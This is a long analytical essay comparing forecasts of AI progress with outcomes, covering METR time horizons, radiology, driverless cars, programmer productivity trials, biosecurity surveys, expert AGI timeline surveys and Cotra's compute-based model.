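When Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Anthropic had released that model on November 24, 2025, which is 402 days before the end of 2026. Everything else depends on $d$. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in the first part of 2025. With the long-run figure, the forecast for the end of the year is:

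$$4.8\times 2^{402/210}\approx 18\text{ hours}$$

The other two rates give very different answers.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 20, 2026 | Forecast for December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 210 days | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 19 hours | 22 hours |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 31 hours | 38 hours |

METR published new results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of those tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, even the steepest of the three lines was about a quarter too low, and the long-run line was too low by a factor of 2.5.

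Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than the recent one, and lay between the two. The outcome is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, about 40 hours, so the full forecast was better than its median alone suggests. In an informal poll, about a dozen staff at METR, which builds the measure, put the chance of passing 32 hours by the end of the year at 29% on average. They too gave a good deal of weight to the slower long-run trend.

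The steepest line was a less obvious choice in January than it seems now. METR (2026) reported that growth through 2025 had been consistent with the historical trend, and the recent rate was based on only a handful of models. Forecasters who expected the curve to keep bending upwards had also just been wrong. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. In a discussion of this result in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted that a line in *AI 2027* put the figure at four hours by the end of that year. It was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

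The members of LEAP who forecast 80% time horizons that spring faced the same choice and chose the slower rates. Their medians ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours, and a new model reached that range while the survey was still open. For GPT-5, the 50% time horizon was five to six times as long as the 80% one. If that ratio still holds, a 50% time horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% time horizon of about seven hours, twice what the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. By the same rough calculation, the 80% time horizon was already close to eight hours in November 2026.

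Superforecasters were closer than experts on that question, although experts had been closer on every AI result in the 2022 tournament. One difference is that the tournament's questions required forecasters to know about unpublicised or very recent research. By 2026, METR's chart was famous and anyone could extend its trend.

The chart is now harder to read. Cotra explains that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person. It had already raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, and it added much longer ones before November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Changing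 the tasks can shift the trend as well as extend it, so part of the difference between 31 and 40 hours may come from the measurement rather than the models.

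## Who better foresees AI's effect on a job, those who do it or those who build AI?

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do when someone gives it a well-defined task and checks the result. But a hospital planning its staff or a student choosing a career needs a forecast of how much of a job AI will take over, and when.

AI can pass a test of a skill long before it changes the job. Most jobs include tasks that the test leaves out. Someone also has to be liable for mistakes, so an employer may keep a person in charge even if the machine makes fewer. Fitting new systems in with old software, regulations and habits can take years. When a service becomes cheaper, customers often want more of it.

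Suppose reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves the time each scan takes to read. Each patient then needs 80% as much of the radiologist's time, so a hospital with the same number of patients could employ 20% fewer radiologists. But if cheaper scans bring in 25% more patients, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Someone who knows only how well AI reads scans can't say whether employment will rise or fall.

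People who build AI usually know more about the technology, while workers know more about the rest of the job. As a result, builders have tended to expect change too soon, and workers to underestimate what AI can do. There are exceptions in both directions. According to Epoch AI, the people who forecast AI's 2025 test scores well expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year, but only about 0.6% did. But they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is one measure of how much people use AI.

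### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody objected.

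Most radiologists who replied expected AI to change their work rather than end it. In December 2016, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that radiologists should become "information specialists" who would leave routine image-reading to AI and interpret the results for other doctors. Some physicians outside radiology were closer to Hinton's view. Around the same time, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel co-wrote a paper warning that AI could end radiology as a thriving specialty.

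Hinton's ten years have passed, and radiologists are in demand. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average salary for radiologists in the US was $571,000 that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

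The Mayo Clinic's growth is probably unusual. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, which is less than 1% a year. These figures also can't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI.

Radiologists do use AI. One at the Mayo Clinic helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). By then US regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even a system that is more accurate on average makes some mistakes that a person wouldn't, so radiologists have to check its decisions.

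Hinton now accepts that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too quickly, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, attributes the error to AI developers not knowing what radiologists do, which fits Hinton's account.

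If hospitals had deferred to Hinton and stopped accepting new radiology trainees in 2016, the US would have had almost no newly trained radiologists from about 2021, since their training takes at least five years after medical school. The New Republic's writer, a doctor training in radiology, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, the heads of car and technology companies made many promises about what driverless cars would do by specific dates. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought most of these promises absurd. On January 1, 2018, he published his own predictions, and he has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

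| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ford will have fully driverless cars in a ride service by 2021 | The driverless-car company Ford backed closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in driverless cars by 2021 | Almost none were |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none |
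| Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | Correct |
| Brooks | 2018 | None with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Brooks | 2018 | None in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Probably correct |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 promises by industry executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as met, even late. Executives can also be wrong about their own companies' plans over much shorter periods. In October 2025 Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. It had started with 30, and in November he said it would only double.

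Brooks's record looks better than it is, because a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct however late the event comes. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. He counts this as correct, although their share in 2025 was under 8.5% and he now calls his date wildly optimistic. On the questions about driverless cars, someone who had answered "not before 2050" every time would have scored about as well.

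Brooks's clearest mistake was the 2032 date, which was eight years too late. He doesn't fully concede it, because Waymo's cars rely on remote staff when they get stuck and on gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. He has a point about the technology. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. But passengers can now order a ride in a car with nobody else in it, which is what most people wanted to know.

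In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreed to count services like Waymo's when scoring his 50-city prediction. By the same standard, he was wrong about 2032. He also declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not then multiply that by five in a year. He will probably still be right, but he declared it too early, because Waymo has grown faster than he assumed. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas in November, so Waymo would need to a little more than triple that number to reach 50. It may be closer than that, because the list of the 100 biggest cities includes suburbs of Phoenix such as Mesa and Chandler.

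Waymo needs more than driving skill to expand. On November 11, 2026, California's motor vehicle regulator barred its driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, and one had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo, which had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, then stopped them nationwide. It had offered them in five of its service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

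The order covered only freeways, so Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo already had about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025, by an estimate Brooks cites, and has since tripled the number of areas it serves. But most human drivers would probably have avoided the mistakes that led to the order, and Langlotz has a similar worry about AI in radiology.

### Programmers and the forecasts of their own speed

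The view that workers know best is harder to defend in software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

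| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 AI experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts came closest, but they expected AI to speed them up when it slowed them down, and they still believed afterward that it had saved them time. None of the 54 AI experts forecast a slowdown, although METR had told them about the study's design and offered them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. At least one economist forecast a slowdown of 82%.

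The experts may have relied on AI's test scores and on earlier trials with small artificial tasks. In one such trial, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew well, so AI had less to add.

The developers were better at comparing tasks. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to save the least. A manager could have used their forecasts to decide which tasks to give to AI, but not to estimate the total effect. The trial was small, and its 95% range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%.

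METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. The true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. If 18% is roughly right for the original group, their forecast of a 24% saving was close but about a year early.

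Workers' own reports of AI's benefits are still hard to trust. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, they thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

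Writing code faster does not always produce more finished software. In 2026 O'Reilly reported that programmers had more code than ever but less of it was reaching production. The success rate of builds, the automated runs that assemble and test a program, had fallen to a five-year low of 70.8%.

### When company leaders predict how much code AI will write

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026.

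For the software industry as a whole, Amodei was wrong on both. According to METR's February update, Anthropic's tool Claude Code accounted for about 4% of the changes that programmers record on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This figure leaves out rival tools and AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, so AI's full share was higher, but almost certainly far below 90%.

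The 90% prediction was much closer to correct inside Anthropic. In January 2026 the company said AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code. Amodei may have seen how quickly his own engineers were changing their habits and assumed that everyone else would follow within months. Most companies have older software, more cautious managers and less access to the people who make the tools.

Other leaders' predictions are harder to score. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do perhaps half of the development work on Meta's AI models within a year, but he did not say how to measure that share. The same month, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that AI would write 95% of code by 2030. That date is still years away, but his prediction looks far less bold now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

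All four men ran or helped to run companies that gain when customers and investors expect AI to spread quickly. Musk's company, for example, sells driver assistance software to people who hope their cars will one day drive themselves. But the four also knew things outsiders didn't. Leaders' figures for what is already happening inside their own companies are useful evidence, particularly if outsiders can check them. Their predictions of when AI will bring changes elsewhere deserve much less weight, because leaders know little about other firms that outsiders don't, and they have the same commercial motive.

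The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation, but even Kwa's assumptions do not imply that research output rose eightfold.

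### Biologists underestimated AI, then overestimated beginners

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. o3 scored 44% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties.

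The experts and the superforecasters made the same error, probably because few people in either group knew how fast AI was improving at this kind of question. The experts knew how difficult virology is, and 78% of them had doctorates, but professional pride can't be the main reason for an error that both groups made.

The error also bears on the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that score. By those estimates, the o3 result should have raised the experts' assessment of the risk fivefold. But the institute surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters later in 2025, using a slightly broader definition of such an outbreak, and their median was again 0.3%. People may be poor at predicting how much a test result will change their minds.

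That later survey also asked forecasters about a laboratory trial, and they made the opposite mistake. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet. The table compares the share who completed the three core tasks with the median forecasts from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues).

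| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, but mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Someone who has done laboratory work for years can easily forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so their median is uncertain.

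The earlier study compared AI with experts on written questions, though Epoch AI cites it as evidence that biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people without expertise. When Hong and colleagues tested beginners in a laboratory, AI models often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have corrected too far, because the trial tested only models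 from mid-2025.

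## Do accurate short-range forecasts show whom to believe about human-level AI?

No forecasts of when AI will match people at most work (*artificial general intelligence*, or AGI) have been settled yet, so readers usually judge forecasters by their records on nearer questions. They assume that people who were right about the next year deserve trust about the next few decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* raises this issue about the people who forecast AI's 2025 test scores well, because many of them expect human-level AI by 2040.

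This reasoning, applied to the past two years, favours people who expect AGI soon. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In January 2025 those leaders implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, though it was unclear what they meant by "AGI".

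But these results all arose because AI improved faster than most people expected. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look skilful in such a period. The experts in the 2022 tournament beat the superforecasters on AI but did worse than them on green hydrogen, possibly because they expected fast progress in both. A good short-range record is also useful here only if the skill carries over to questions about human-level AI. 80,000 Hours points out that superforecasters earned their rank on current events, and that their skill may not extend to distant and radically new ones.

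### What 38 questions can show

The tournament's participants also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. When 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 participants, chance alone would usually produce a correlation within about 0.15 of zero, so a strong link should have been visible if the 38 questions measured skill well. They probably didn't measure it well, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and nearly everyone does well on those. Luck in the scores also makes real correlations look weaker. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.09.

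The result relates forecasters' short-range accuracy to their opinions about risk. Nobody can measure their long-range accuracy yet, so the result doesn't show that accurate short-range forecasters are no better than others at long range. If the accurate forecasters had agreed about the risks, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously, but they didn't. The estimates were also of risks, so they provide little evidence about who has the right date for AGI.

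One of the tournament's questions does concern AGI. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts much more than a no would favour the superforecasters, because the experts gave a yes nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters gave a no only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99% against 91%).

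### One survey, several dates

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 edition, it emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation by 2116.

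Both dates are the years in which the average of the respondents' forecasts reached a 50% chance, not the typical respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves.

The 69-year gap is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts also told respondents to both questions to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. The gap was at least as large in the earlier surveys.

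| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, lists several possible explanations. Respondents may have thought of "tasks" as narrow or purely mental, and of "occupations" as including physical work. Earlier questions may also have influenced them. Before giving a date for all occupations, they considered surgeons, truck drivers and two other jobs, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That probably made a late date seem reasonable. The 2116 date also depends partly on the curve fitted to the answers, since many respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years.

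Even the wording of the time scale affected the answers. The table shows how far away the 2023 respondents put human-level performance under each version of the question.

| Method | Years away |
|---|---|
| All tasks, naming a year for a given probability | 17 |
| Extrapolating progress in the respondent's own area | 19 |
| All tasks, both wordings combined | 24 |
| All tasks, giving a probability for a set year | 34 |
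| All occupations | 93 |

These researchers' answers depended on how they were asked, whereas an astronomer would give the same date for the next eclipse however someone asked. Most of the researchers apparently had no worked-out view of the subject and made up an answer on the spot. This is understandable, since they work on improving AI systems and few of them study automation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that producing a single date from such answers takes several judgement calls. One analysis that pooled the answers to both questions arrived at 2073, a date that neither group gave.

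The second row of the table comes closest to trend modelling. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If it had covered a third in ten years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. This calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. It may be more informative than the researchers' direct answers because it draws on progress they had watched for years.

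### Good forecasts in 2016, poor ones in 2022

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as transcribing speech or writing a school essay. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of them within five and a half years, and judged that it had reached ten. The researchers' Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long or two-thirds as long.

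The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who gave all 32 the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of the individual tasks therefore improved their score only a little, though Levermore made it somewhat worse by rounding their probabilities down.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 forecasts with those from the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to a similar group. By mid-2023, the 2016 forecasts had been too early about as often as too late. But nine milestones had arrived sooner than the 2022 group expected, and none later. Some of the nine came from trick questions about things AI could already do. ChatGPT achieved the other five about three months after the survey closed, while the researchers' median forecasts for them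 had ranged from four to ten years.

Alexander explains this by saying that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. "About six years" conveys that a problem is hard but solvable. If the problem is solved in 2023, that answer will look prescient from someone who gave it in 2016 but not from someone who gave it in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. A good record over five years therefore didn't carry over to the next survey of the same profession, even for questions only a few years ahead.

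Mathematics provides one of the few distant forecasts in the survey that we can already check. The 2016 group, which was well calibrated on near milestones, gave a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. AI was doing so by 2026, four decades earlier. In 2022 the median was 2037, still about 11 years too late. However, this is only one field, and progress in it surprised almost everyone.

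Experts also disagree with each other, which is another reason to doubt that their average forecast reflects shared knowledge. When LEAP asked its experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them said at least 81% and another quarter said at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### Are experts' dates any different from other people's?

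For years, the standard evidence that AI experts have no special insight into AGI was a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, reduced each to a single year, and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Both groups often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

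Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the comparison was a mistake because Armstrong and Sotala's data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both categories. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title.

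The predictions looked quite different across professions. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. Armstrong calculated the other columns for Grace's correction.

| Group | Median date | Predicted 10–25 years away | Predicted over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
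| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These differences could come from knowledge or from selection. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers would tend to give early dates even if they knew no more than anyone else. Selection also affects which predictions are published. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who make public predictions expect human-level AI sooner than people who are surveyed more randomly.

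Armstrong and Sotala's other argument doesn't depend on the faulty column. They reasoned that forecasters don't meet one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition because they get no feedback on AGI. They added that people can often predict how long hard work will take but can't predict insight. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they said is very hard to date in advance.

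### The panel's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would meet a stricter definition of AGI. Under this definition, a system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065.

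Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Combining the experts' medians implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. The forecasts were also about whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may happen some time after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report that confused forecasts of what panellists would think with forecasts of what would happen.

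The panel has not yet updated its AGI dates, but it has raised its estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 nine months later, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes are small, given that AI progress repeatedly exceeded the panel's forecasts during that period.

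It is hard to know how far those misses should move the AGI date. The experts had given 2030 for eight-hour tasks at 80% success, which AI was probably close to by late 2026. Their AGI date of 2050 becomes about 2047 if they overestimate the time needed by a fixed number of years, but about 2030 if they overestimate it by a fixed ratio. Their record doesn't favour one correction over the other. Choosing between experts and superforecasters changes the date by only three years.

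### Cotra's model, premise by premise

Trend modellers hoped to avoid such guesswork. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimated when the computing needed for human-level AI would become affordable. In simplified form it has five premises:

1. An AI as capable as a person needs about as much computing power as a human brain.
2. Training it takes far more computing than running it, by an amount researchers can estimate.
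3. Computing will keep getting cheaper at a roughly predictable rate.
4. Budgets for the largest AI projects will keep growing.
5. Once a project can afford the training, human-level AI will follow without waiting for a missing idea.

In 2020 the training would have cost trillions of dollars. The model's date is when falling costs meet rising budgets:

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{C}{A}$$

Here $C$ is the computing the training needs, $A$ is the most that anyone can afford today, and $d$ is how long the affordable amount takes to double. If $C$ is a million times $A$ and $d$ is 1.5 years, $T$ is about 30 years. An error of a factor of ten in $C$ moves the date by only five years, so the method is more robust than it looks. But Cotra's estimates of $C$ ranged from the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood to the computing done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, a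 difference of about 17 powers of ten, or 85 years at the same rate. Cotra weighted the possibilities by judgement and got a median of 2052.

Premises 3 and 4 extend measured trends and have held up well. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the other premises, which don't extend measured trends. He argued that brains and AI systems work so differently that we can't infer how much computing one needs from how much the other uses. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and expected machines to match it by about 2010.

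Cotra had anticipated part of this objection, and her argument that computing power would matter more than new ideas convinced Alexander. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was better at setting bounds than at picking a year. Evolution produced intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution used should probably succeed too. This is a reasonable argument that AGI is likely this century, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 2035 and 2060.

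In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to 2040, partly because, according to Alexander, GPT models had been more impressive than expected. Cotra also set a lower threshold for what counted and corrected some inputs, including the cost of computing. In late 2023 Cotra expected AI to be able to do 99% of remote jobs in about 13 years. Trends in computing might have justified some of these revisions, but much of the change came from watching what AI could do, as Yudkowsky's objection would suggest. Cotra placed third in the survey of 2025 test scores despite having moved the long-range date by 12 years in two years.

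Metaculus forecasters have also beaten simple baselines on AI questions, but their predicted date for an early form of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It then moved later for no obvious reason, before becoming sharply earlier in April 2022.

Newer forecasting models use METR's time horizons instead of the brain as their reference point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because measured growth was faster. He also lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast about six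 months earlier.

By August the team accepted that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to such a system (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also noted strong disagreement about whether growth will keep accelerating. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes a little over ten doublings. At a constant four months each, these would take until late 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date relies on faster growth.

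### When AI does the research

One reason to expect acceleration is that AI may take over AI research. So far, people have done the work behind these trends. If AI systems begin to do most of it, each improvement could speed up the next, and the old growth rate would no longer apply. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this structural break.

Practitioners are divided on whether automating AI research would create a feedback loop that greatly speeds up progress. In the 2023 survey, 299 researchers judged the argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to AI Impacts, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about even odds. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026)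 interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they may also have joined those companies because they expect rapid progress.

In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, with *effective compute* growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The median expert gave such a speedup a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

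The two groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI could do this, which a test could settle. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the experts don't represent the field because METR chose them for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI.

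AI can also speed up research before it can replace human researchers, by writing code and running experiments. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to track this speed-up directly. They estimate how many times as fast programmers at the leading companies work with AI, subtract one to get the gain, and extend the gain's growth. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast today and the gain doubles every year, they will work twice as fast in a year and three times as fast in two. Unless companies measure the speed-up in controlled trials, this trend will depend on programmers' own estimates. In METR's first trial, programmers were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

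## Which features of a question about AI tell how much weight each source deserves?

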